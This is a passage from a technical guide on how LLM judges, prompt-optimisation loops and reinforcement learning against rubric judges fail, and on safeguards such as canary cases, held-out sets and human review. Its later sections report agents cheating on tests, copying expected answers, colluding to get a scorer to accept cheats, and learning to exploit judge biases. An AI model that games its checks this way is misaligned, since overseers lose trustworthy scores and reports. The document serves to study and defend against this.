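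Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91–93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they all made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

If two judges each miss a share q of bad work and their errors have a correlation of ρ, both miss

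q² + ρq(1 − q)

With q = 0.10 and ρ = 0.56, this is 6.0% instead of 1%. The table applies it to the company's 800 good and 200 bad changes, for judges that each pass 96% of good work, with the same correlation among their false rejects. (The correlation comes from comparisons between answers, so it is only a rough guide to a gate on code.)

| Gate | Good changes shipped | Bad changes shipped | Shipping pays if L/G is below |
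|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 768 | 20 | 38 |
| Two independent judges | 737 | 2 | 369 |
| Two judges with correlated errors | 754 | 12 | 62 |

The second judge still catches eight bad changes, but a team that assumed independence would expect it to catch 18.

Larger panels have the same weakness. The number of independent judges that would carry as much information as n correlated ones is roughly

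n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine models from seven families with the majority verdict of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. The panel did no better than its best member on two other question sets, and only 0.2 points better on this one. Some of these questions are ambiguous even to people, so a panel may do better on clearer ones.

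Asking more judges sometimes helps. Iyengar found that using the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single verdict raised success by up to 4.8 points on difficult science questions. It had almost no effect on mathematics, where at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers.

Judges from different companies may still make the same mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' test, leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07, but the small models were much less accurate, and adding them didn't reliably improve the majority vote. For a gate, a second check that uses different evidence, such as a test or a database query, will probably work better than another model reading the same text. A team can measure how much a second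 check adds by labelling some bad changes and counting how many it catches that the first check missed.

### When to ask a person

Holding a change for a person makes sense when the answer is uncertain and a mistake is expensive. Suppose a good change gains £100, a bad one costs £400, and a review costs £30 and always gives the right answer. Review is better than shipping when

P(bad) × 400 > 30

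which means when the change has more than a 7.5% chance of being bad. It is better than discarding the change when P(good) × 100 is more than 30, or when the chance of its being bad is below 70%.

At these prices, the company's judge saves no reviews. The changes it passes have a 16.3% chance of being bad and those it fails have a 61% chance, so both groups should go to a person. If the reviewers don't have time for everything, they should start with the passes, because a review saves about £35 on each pass, compared with £9 on a reject that the company would otherwise discard.

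A judge that reports its confidence can do better, because some of its passes will fall below 7.5%. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) uses a chain of judges, in which a cheap judge gives a verdict only when its estimated confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a stronger one. The threshold is set on human-labelled cases and guarantees, with high probability, a chosen rate of agreement with people. Cases where no judge is confident enough can go to a person. *SCOPE* (2026) offers a similar guarantee for comparisons between two answers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sends uncertain cases to a second evaluation method before the judge abstains, which leaves fewer for people.

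These guarantees hold only if new work resembles the labelled cases, so a new agent or a round of optimisation can break them. They also cover only average agreement over all accepted verdicts, which can be high because most of the work is good. For a gate, the team should use labelled changes that the judge passed to set a threshold that limits the share of bad ones.

A simpler rule is to send work to a person when the judges disagree, but faults that every judge overlooks will still get through. A person should therefore also review a random sample of the work that the judges confidently pass.

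### Releasing to a few users first

A canary release sends a change to a small share of users or machines before everyone else gets it. (Canary cases are unrelated: they are planted tests.) Teams can also start with a shadow release, which runs the new version on real requests without showing anyone its answers.

Suppose the company releases each change to 5% of users first and catches 60% of the bad ones there. If harm grows in proportion to the number of users, a bad change does on average 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 100%, or 43%, of the harm it would do in a full release. Shipping what the judge passes is then worthwhile even if the harm of a bad change in a full release would be up to about 12 times the benefit of a good one, compared with five times without the staged release. Releasing in stages only helps with faults that show up quickly, and badly organised code can pass through every stage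 without causing an error.

*Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks every code and configuration change entering production at Meta.

1. The change goes to a small group of machines or a small region.
2. After a set waiting time, the system compares measures such as crashes and error rates with those from similar machines without the change. Both groups see the same daily peaks in traffic, so a busy hour is less likely to look like a fault.
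3. If the measures are healthy, the change moves on to a larger group.
4. If not, most pipelines restore the previous version automatically. Some pause and call an engineer instead.

Testing a single change can be fast because it can receive thousands of requests within minutes, whereas comparing revert rates between two agents takes thousands of changes. Meta still lets teams skip some checks on the smallest groups, where the result would be mostly due to chance.

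False alarms were the main ongoing problem, since each one delayed a release and led engineers to ignore the next. Over one year, Meta reduced the false positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, partly by letting teams test a proposed check on 30 days of past data before using it. Two senior engineers reviewed 500 failures and largely confirmed the figure. KL and colleagues don't report how many bad changes the system missed.

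The same method works for a new version of an agent. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests rolling back when the agent leaks data or its pattern of tool calls becomes abnormal. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the criteria before release and using either strict limits or a statistical test designed for repeated checks. Riskier changes should get a longer trial and stricter approval. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) recommends restoring the whole configuration rather than the model alone, because an older model may not work with newer prompts or data.

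### Actions that nobody can undo

A rollback restores the software but doesn't undo everything it did. If an agent has sent 500 customers messages with the wrong refund amount, restoring the previous version won't unsend them. The shipping rule still applies, but L is larger because the company can't count on a rollback to limit the damage.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by how fully someone can reverse them. Exact reversal has three conditions:

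- a complete record of the previous state exists
- the agent, or whoever it acts for, can restore that state without anyone else's help
- no outsider has seen or acted on the change

Deliberately sending content to an outsider is always in R4, even if the sender can delete the message. By default, the gate sends anything in R2 or above for approval.

Classifying actions is hard. Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 tools, but when one of them reviewed a sample of 148 with help from an AI, his ratings matched only 75 of the labels and were stricter in most of the other cases. Restoring a backup can also lose work. In their tests, a saved copy of a file brought back the old text but erased what a colleague had added since. Restoring the copy only if nobody had edited the file in the meantime avoided this.

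Stricter gates can be limited to the actions that are hard to reverse. In *MemTX* (2026), an agent can use reversible tools freely, but it can't issue a refund until it has settled whether the customer is entitled to one. A team can also make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the kettle shop holds each reply and refund in a queue for half an hour, a script can check the refund amount against the order, and somebody can still cancel either one.

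## When the loop rewrites the agent's instructions to score higher

When a team uses scores to improve an agent, the easiest part to change is the prompt, the instructions the agent reads before each task. In prompt optimisation, a program runs the agent on a set of test cases, has a second language model rewrite the prompt in response to the failures, keeps the new version if it scores better, and repeats the process.

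Prompts can also change during ordinary work. *Self-Improving Coding Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes loops in which a coding agent takes a task from a list, commits its change if the tests pass, and adds what it learned to a file that later agents read. If a bad change passes the tests, the agent may recommend it in the file.

Melnyk and Dai (2026), in *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent*, describe one round of prompt optimisation with a Google tool that Dai helped build. An AI travel agent's final message sometimes ignored a customer's change of plan. An LLM judge found this failure in 21% of simulated conversations (only four cases). The tool proposed adding three sentences to the prompt, a developer approved them, and the failure rate fell to 5%, apparently a single case. The new prompt may well be better, but a drop from four failures to one could easily be luck.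 The team also retested the fix with the same evaluation that had produced the failures it was based on.

### Picking the best of a hundred

A prompt's score has two parts:

score = quality + error

Suppose a loop tries 100 prompts, and the prompts' quality and the evaluator's errors are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of one unit. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41 units.

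The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt scores about 3.5 units above average. Since quality and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, they also contribute equally to the winner's lead. Its quality is only about 1.8 units above average, and the rest is luck. In general, the real share of the gain is

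variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

| Spread of errors | Gain in score | Gain in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Half the spread of quality | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal to it | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Twice the spread of quality | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The least accurate evaluator produces the largest measured gain and leads the loop to the worst prompt. The loop still helps in all three cases, and the team can get a fair estimate by scoring the winning prompt again on new test cases, provided the evaluator's errors on those are unrelated to its earlier errors.

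A few very large errors do more damage. Suppose the evaluator is exact except that each prompt has a 2% chance of triggering a fault that adds ten units to its score, whatever its quality. With 100 prompts, there is an 87% chance that at least one triggers the fault, and a prompt that does will almost certainly win. The average gain in quality is 0.8 units, less than the 1.3 that the loop would gain by trying only ten prompts. If errors have heavy tails, meaning there is always some chance of a much larger one, the winner's quality can fall back towards the average as the loop tries more prompts.

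*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for an agent that had to write a compiler. One candidate was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the tests visible to the search and 43% of the held-out tests. The search ranked it below a program that had memorised the visible tests and passed 97% of them but none of the held-out ones.

The calculation also assumes that each prompt's error is independent of the others. In a real loop, a new prompt is usually a revision of the last winner and keeps whatever made that one score well. If the judge scores a certain phrase too highly, later versions will contain it, and the loop can then find another. These errors add up over the rounds. Scoring the winner on new cases doesn't remove them, because the same judge will score the same phrases too highly there as well.

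### Prompts that won for the wrong reason

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* is a field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, who ran such loops in production for several months in 2026. He used ten sets of test cases, nine on contracts and compliance and one on code quality. Most sets had fewer than 20 cases, all the models came from one family, and the pass rates come from single runs, so the percentages are rough. The report still shows in detail how a loop can go wrong.

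One loop rewrote a judge's prompt to bring its 1-to-5 ratings of code closer to reference ratings. The optimising model replaced the rubric with a placeholder. The judge then stopped returning ratings in the expected format, and the program that read its replies filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points and the loop adopted the prompt without a rubric. A person found the mistake in an audit.

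In another loop, the optimiser changed the agent's prompt because of a wrong label. A program that imported reviewers' decisions marked a contract as compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. One contract with this label lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the evaluation counted that as a false alarm, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt. In an ordinary evaluation, the wrong label would have affected the score on only one case, but in this loop it led to the removal of rules that the agent needed for other contracts.

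In a third case, the optimiser had the agent use certain terms in every explanation because they made the judge more likely to pass it. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding faults in contracts.

Some agents also inflated their scores in early runs by copying expected answers they came across in their working environment. On a set of 47 contract cases they scored 100%, compared with 68.1% in a clean environment without the answers. The same happened on five other sets, where the clean scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. A loop that compares prompts by these scores would favour any wording that makes agents more likely to look for the answers.

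### Six attempts to improve the judge

Wahi also tried to make the code-quality judge more accurate by rewriting its prompt. The judge rated 54 repositories, and the table shows how many ratings exactly matched the reference, along with the average error in points.

| Round | Change | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions | 24 | 0.69 |
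| 3 | A cap on scores for memory leaks on servers | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | A cap for a similar leak in user interfaces | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 | 0.57 |

Only the last change clearly helped, and it didn't change the rubric's wording. A judge that gives its score first may then write reasons to justify it. Wahi concludes that a judge can ignore an instruction in a rubric but can't avoid a fixed order of output.

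The evidence for this is weak. The best and worst rounds differ by only five repositories, and most of the reference ratings came from a model. Still, putting the reasons first takes almost no effort, so it is worth trying. The judge's prompt also overfit the 15 repositories used to tune it. It matched 80% of the ratings on those, which implies only about 41% on the other 39.

### Gaming without an optimiser

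A model's output can drift towards what its evaluator scores highly even if neither the model nor its prompt changes. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 rewrite 23 college application essays five times each, using scores and advice from a second copy of the same model. Three people scored each version without seeing the earlier ones.

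The judge's marks rose well above the human marks, which fell for the last version. On grammar, both the judge's and the human marks kept rising. When another copy of the judge saw one essay at a time, without the earlier conversation, its marks stayed close to the human ones. The gap was also no longer statistically significant when author and judge saw different amounts of that conversation. GPT-4 had a milder form of the problem. Both models are old, but giving the judge only the current version is an easy precaution.

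With coding agents, the evaluator is usually a set of tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to contradict the task descriptions. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any pass meant that an agent had put the tests first. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks where one expected result was wrong, and 54% of those where two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%. The researchers couldn't always tell whether an agent had misread the task or made up an excuse, so some passes may have been honest misunderstandings.

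Small changes to the set-up had large effects. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when prompted to pass all tests, and in 1% when prompted to stop and report a faulty one. On the larger SWE-bench tasks, a strict prompt lowered the rate only from 66% to 54%. The rate fell to 9% when the agent could also end the session by asking for a person. Without that option, the loop kept returning the failed tests for another attempt, despite the instruction to stop. The option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but also lowered the agents' success on ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only was a compromise that stopped agents from editing them but not from finding other ways to pass.

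Some newer models still do this. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat to pass it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 30 of 68 agents cheated when the prompt included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without it. A prompt optimiser could easily produce such a sentence by chance, and anyone reading the new prompt would probably find it harmless.

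Agents also copied one another. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Labelling cheats as rejected reduced the cheating but did not stop it. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

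A team that shows its agent examples of accepted work should therefore remove bad examples rather than just label them. Written notes seem to carry less risk. A fresh agent given only the notes of an agent that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen no cheat. These results come from a single-author preprint about one kind of faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

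In July 2026, agents in a security evaluation at OpenAI worked together for days to get their scorer to accept cheats, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), which summarizes an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research.

### How to count a cheat

A team that discovers cheating has to decide how to count the affected results. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 60 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 20. Its success rate is 60% if cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 75% if the team excludes those tasks.

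In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
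| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheats removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

For a team deciding what to ship, a change that only appears to work counts as a failure, even if the agent could have done better. In a prompt-optimisation loop, the team needs to count these failures before it compares prompts. Otherwise the loop may keep the prompt that produced the most cheating.

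### Keeping the judge from having the last word

Wahi responded to his failures by dividing the work among several models and giving fixed checks authority over all of them.

1. One model reads the failed cases and explains what went wrong, without suggesting new wording.
2. A second model drafts a small change to the prompt.
3. Fixed checks reject the draft if it adds more than one example, normally if it edits more than two instructions, or if it tells the agent to open files or run commands. The new prompt must also keep the required output format.
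4. A third model reviews the text, mainly for whether the change would help on new cases.
5. A coordinating agent applies the change and runs the tests again. If the pass rate falls and the models can't repair the change within three attempts, it restores the old prompt.

Only the coordinating agent has tools, so the other models can't look for answers or apply their own proposals. The reviewing model, like a judge that decides whether work ships, can't overrule a failed check. Testing uses nearly all the computing. In one run, the tests used about 45 million tokens (the units of text that models process), while diagnosing, drafting and reviewing together used about 15,000.

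The third step can't detect a rule that only fits the test cases. To catch one, the reviewer checks whether the rule would still be right for an entirely new set of cases. At the kettle shop, "refuse refunds more than 30 days after delivery" passes because it comes from the shop's policy. "Refuse refunds above £40" fails if the model inferred it from three cases that happened to involve expensive kettles.

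In about fifty rounds, the safeguards stopped or reversed 13 changes.

| Reason | Changes |
|---|---|
| Pass rate fell after the change | 6 |
| Told the agent to use files or commands | 3 |
| Too many examples | 2 |
| Rubric replaced by a placeholder | 1 |
| Passed an impossible case | 1 |

The six drops in pass rate are the strongest evidence that a reviewing model isn't enough, because the reviewing model had approved all six changes, including one that cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. The total of 13 is less convincing, partly because it includes the placeholder prompt, which the loop had adopted and a person had found. Both rejections for too many examples may also have been avoidable, since the drafting model's instructions allowed three examples while the check allowed one. There was also no comparison with a loop that lacked the safeguards.

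The reviewer is still an LLM judge, and the drafting model can revise a rejected change up to three times after seeing the reviewer's objections. A change accepted on the third attempt may be better, or it may only be better at passing review. The fixed checks catch only what someone thought to list. They can't decide which of two faults in a contract is more serious, or whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing.

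### Cases the optimiser never sees

A held-out set is a group of cases that the team keeps out of the optimisation and uses only to check the result. It is especially necessary when there are few test cases. Suppose a team tries twenty prompts that would each pass 70% of cases in the long run. On 20 test cases, with independent results, the highest-scoring prompt will pass about 88% on average. On new cases, that prompt will average 70%.

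Wahi's loop splits the cases once, at the start, into a training set and a held-out set with similar shares of passes and failures. The loop shows the models only the training cases. The coordinating agent records the overall pass rate on the held-out cases but never looks at individual failures, since they might influence the next prompt. If there are fewer than 20 cases in total, the loop skips the held-out set.

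On his largest set, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. He considers this the one result in the report that supports a claim about new cases. But 10.5 points is only two of the 19 cases, and a repeat run with nothing changed could shift the result by one case. A small set can reveal a very large drop in the pass rate, but to reliably detect a rise from 70% to 80%, a team needs roughly 290 cases per prompt if it tests the two prompts on separate cases. It often needs fewer if it runs both prompts on the same cases.

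Held-out cases should also differ in kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* had agents build whole programs from scratch, with visible tests for single features and held-out tests for combinations of those features. Nearly all agents did well on the visible tests, but one database program passed all of them and only 35% of the held-out ones, because its parts didn't work together. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, although when they inspected the failures, they found that most were incomplete work and deliberate exploits were rare. The worst gaps were larger for bigger programs. Showing agents some tests of combinations reduced the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9 but increased it by 25 points on the compiler task, so better visible tests don't replace hidden ones.

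Held-out cases can't reveal a fault in the judge if the same judge scores them. The prompt that raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating the judge's wording would probably have done just as well on new cases. To catch this, someone has to compare outputs from the old and new prompts without knowing which is which or seeing the judge's verdicts. A few dozen pairs would be enough to show that only the wording had changed, despite the 57-point gain.

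Like StrongDM's held-back scenarios, the set becomes a less reliable test as the team uses its scores to choose between prompts, so the final check needs a separate set.

### Cases that nobody should pass

Wahi discovered the copied answers because of a broken test case, whose reference answer mistakenly treated a full stop in a standard opening clause as a serious violation. The agents with perfect scores reported this violation, which no honest analysis of the contract would have found. He has since planted such cases, called canary cases, on purpose. An agent that passes one has probably seen the answers.

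His loop starts an audit when an agent scores 100%. It is safer to start one whenever an agent passes a canary, because an agent that copies only some of the answers may never reach 100%. Each canary's expected answer has to be specific enough that nobody would guess it, since a canary with a yes-or-no answer would raise a false alarm about half the time. The team should also leave canaries out of the score that the loop optimizes, so that passing one never helps a prompt get selected.

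A team can make a canary for a coding agent by changing one test so that it contradicts the task description, as Zhong and colleagues did for their tasks. The agent should report the faulty test. If it passes the test, it is putting the tests above its instructions, even if it has seen no answers.

Canaries wouldn't have caught the deleted tax rules, the gutted rubric or the imitation of the judge's phrasing, because none of those helped an agent pass an impossible case. An agent could also recognise a canary and fail it on purpose. Wahi hasn't seen this happen, but the scores wouldn't show it if an agent did it well.

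## When the score is used to train the agent

Prompt optimisation changes only the instructions an agent reads. A team that can train the agent's model, for instance because it is open, can also use the evaluator's scores to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. This is reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward.

Three studies from 2026 used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) to train models on scores that an LLM judge gave based on a rubric.

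1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, for example 16.
2. The judge scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation 0.1, an answer that scored 0.9 gets +2.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write answers like those with positive numbers and less likely to write answers like those with negative ones.
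5. The process starts again with new prompts and continues for hundreds of rounds.

Suppose the kettle shop trains its agent this way, and its judge gives extra credit to any reply that claims "I have checked this with our refunds team". At first, the agent writes this in one reply out of 10,000. If the shop only selected the best of 100 replies, the claim would appear among them about 1% of the time, and the agent would be no more likely to write it again. But if each training round contains 1,600 replies, the claim appears about once every six rounds at first, and training makes the agent more likely to write it each time. If its odds grow by an average of 10% a round, it will be in half of all replies after about 97 rounds.

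Training on the judge's score changes what the model tends to write, so it can expose errors in the judge that would almost never come up if the score were only used to select among the model's usual outputs.

### Scores that rise while quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against an imperfect score. Human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. (A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer.) They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with the gold model, trained smaller reward models on those labels as proxies, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

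The gold score rose at first, then fell while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation. They found that the gold score followed one formula for selecting the best of n answers and another for reinforcement learning:

selection: gold score = d(α − βd)

training: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means the proxy's errors cancel them sooner. With selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers fitted the selection formula on up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

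In the calculation with a hundred prompts, errors were independent and normally distributed, and a higher score always meant some gain in quality. Errors of that kind can't explain a fall in quality, so optimisation must have reached answers that the proxy overrated by much more than usual.

At the same proxy score, selection and training gave similar gold scores, and training reached a higher peak gold score. The danger of training is that it can easily continue long past that peak, whereas even choosing the best of 60,000 answers moves a model only a limited distance.

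Larger proxies and more labelled data reduced overoptimisation. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that combining several reward models can also help. Many teams add a penalty for moving away from the original model, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments this improved quality no more than stopping training earlier did, though they thought the result might depend on their settings.

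Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much labelled data helps. With M labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the largest possible gain in quality grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Once K exceeds log M, more training can't add anything because the labels contain no further information. Going from 10,000 labeled comparisons to 100,000 raises this ceiling by only about 12%. The formula closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. It applies to reward models trained on comparisons, so it may not hold for a general-purpose language model that scores answers with a rubric.

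### A weak judge and a strong one

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested how much the quality of such a judge matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge and once with a strong one, keeping everything else the same.

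A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers as training went on, using the same rubrics. The panel's verdicts had no effect on training. To measure gaming, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the training judge had just begun to accept, meaning that it rejected them at one checkpoint and accepted them at the next, 25 steps later. The exploitation rate is

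weight of newly accepted criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly accepted criteria

If the training judge newly accepts 200 criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects 80 of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
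| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in this rate is more informative than its level, because a judge that makes random mistakes will newly accept some criteria at every checkpoint even if the answers haven't changed. Part of the initial 39% therefore isn't gaming. The rate can also rise because real improvements have run out, so it helps to look at the panel's score too. Under the weak judge in medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was down to 0.36 by step 450, while the training judge's own score kept rising until the end or very near it.

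The problem persisted with larger agents. For models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine under the weak judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

The medical models were also tested on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The paper reports that this model lost 25% of its gain, but the loss calculated from these scores is about 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

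Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly accepted criteria into three types. The examples here are from the kettle shop.

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. A reply might only apologise when the criterion asks for an apology and a refund.
- In 34.6%, it accepted something the answer never stated. A reply that doesn't mention returning the kettle might get credit for telling the customer to keep it.
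- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but different, such as a general remark about refund times in place of the promised five working days.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Language models sorted the mistakes, so the percentages are approximate. Criteria that each check only one thing should reduce the first type, but the other two depend on how carefully the judge reads.

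### Worse answers that meet the rubric

A more accurate judge can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had a panel of three models compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong judge. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, it preferred the original on 78.4%.

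| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, while only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding errors and unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Longer answers met more of the criteria for what to include but also contained more false claims.

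The judges without rubrics still had instructions that favoured the original model. They had to rate conciseness separately and score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A different prompt might have produced a smaller reversal. The fall in factual correctness is harder to attribute to the prompt, although it also depends on the judges' ability to spot false medical claims.

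On HealthBench, which puts more of its weight on avoiding faults, the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because nobody retrained the model with more criteria for what to avoid. A team that trains on its rubric should still add such criteria first, since a gap in the rubric that hardly matters for ordinary replies can affect everything a trained agent writes.

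### Can the panel be trusted?

The exploitation rate is accurate only if the panel is right when it disagrees with the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against experts' labels on 100 medical and 100 science prompts, with about 3,200 labels in each subject. They used an F1 score that weights accepted and rejected criteria equally.

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
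| GPT-4o-mini (weak training judge) | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong training judge) | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Individual panel models | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

The panel's judgments were no closer to the experts' than the strong training judge's were. This test therefore gives little reason to trust the panel over that judge when they disagree, and some of the 15–28% exploitation measured under the strong judge may reflect the panel's mistakes. The three panel models also agreed with each other on more than 95% of criteria, so requiring all three to reject a criterion probably adds less certainty than it would with independent judges.

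The case against the weak judge is stronger. It agreed less with the experts' labels, and a panel that was always too strict by the same amount would not produce a rising exploitation rate. But a panel that became stricter as answers grew longer could. The experts' labels can't rule this out, because they were for answers from GPT-4 models, not from the trained ones. HealthBench doesn't settle it either, because GPT-4.1 applied the physicians' rubrics. The missing test is for experts to compare answers from early and late in training without knowing which are which.

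### Planting a bias in the judge

Real judges have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting a known bias:

reward = judge's ordinary score + 0.5 × bonus

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a bonus of 1 whenever a second judge found a chosen feature in the answer. They used four features: certain words, a phrase of blessing, praise for the answer itself, and a particular layout. They trained the model with each feature on two tasks, following instructions and answering health questions. In six of the eight runs, the model learned to collect the bonus, and the reward kept rising while the ordinary score stalled or fell.

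| Planted feature | Task | Step at which gaming began | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing | health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Certain words | health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Certain words | instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Layout | instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A ratio of 1 means it was equally common in both. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the ordinary score discouraged it, and the model took much longer to learn to use it for reward. There were only six runs, and the pattern depends heavily on the two with self-praise. Still, those two runs show that an early check can be falsely reassuring, because neither showed any sign at step 400 of the gaming that came later.

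Gaming also harmed the models' abilities. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and one trained without a planted bias scored 47.4. The model that learned to praise itself scored 36.1, worse than before training. The other two gaming models trained on health questions scored 44.4 and 43.2, slightly better than the untrained model. On Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a model as evaluator, some of the gaming models did as well as those that had not learned to game. Wang and colleagues suggest that the evaluator may have rewarded the same tricks.

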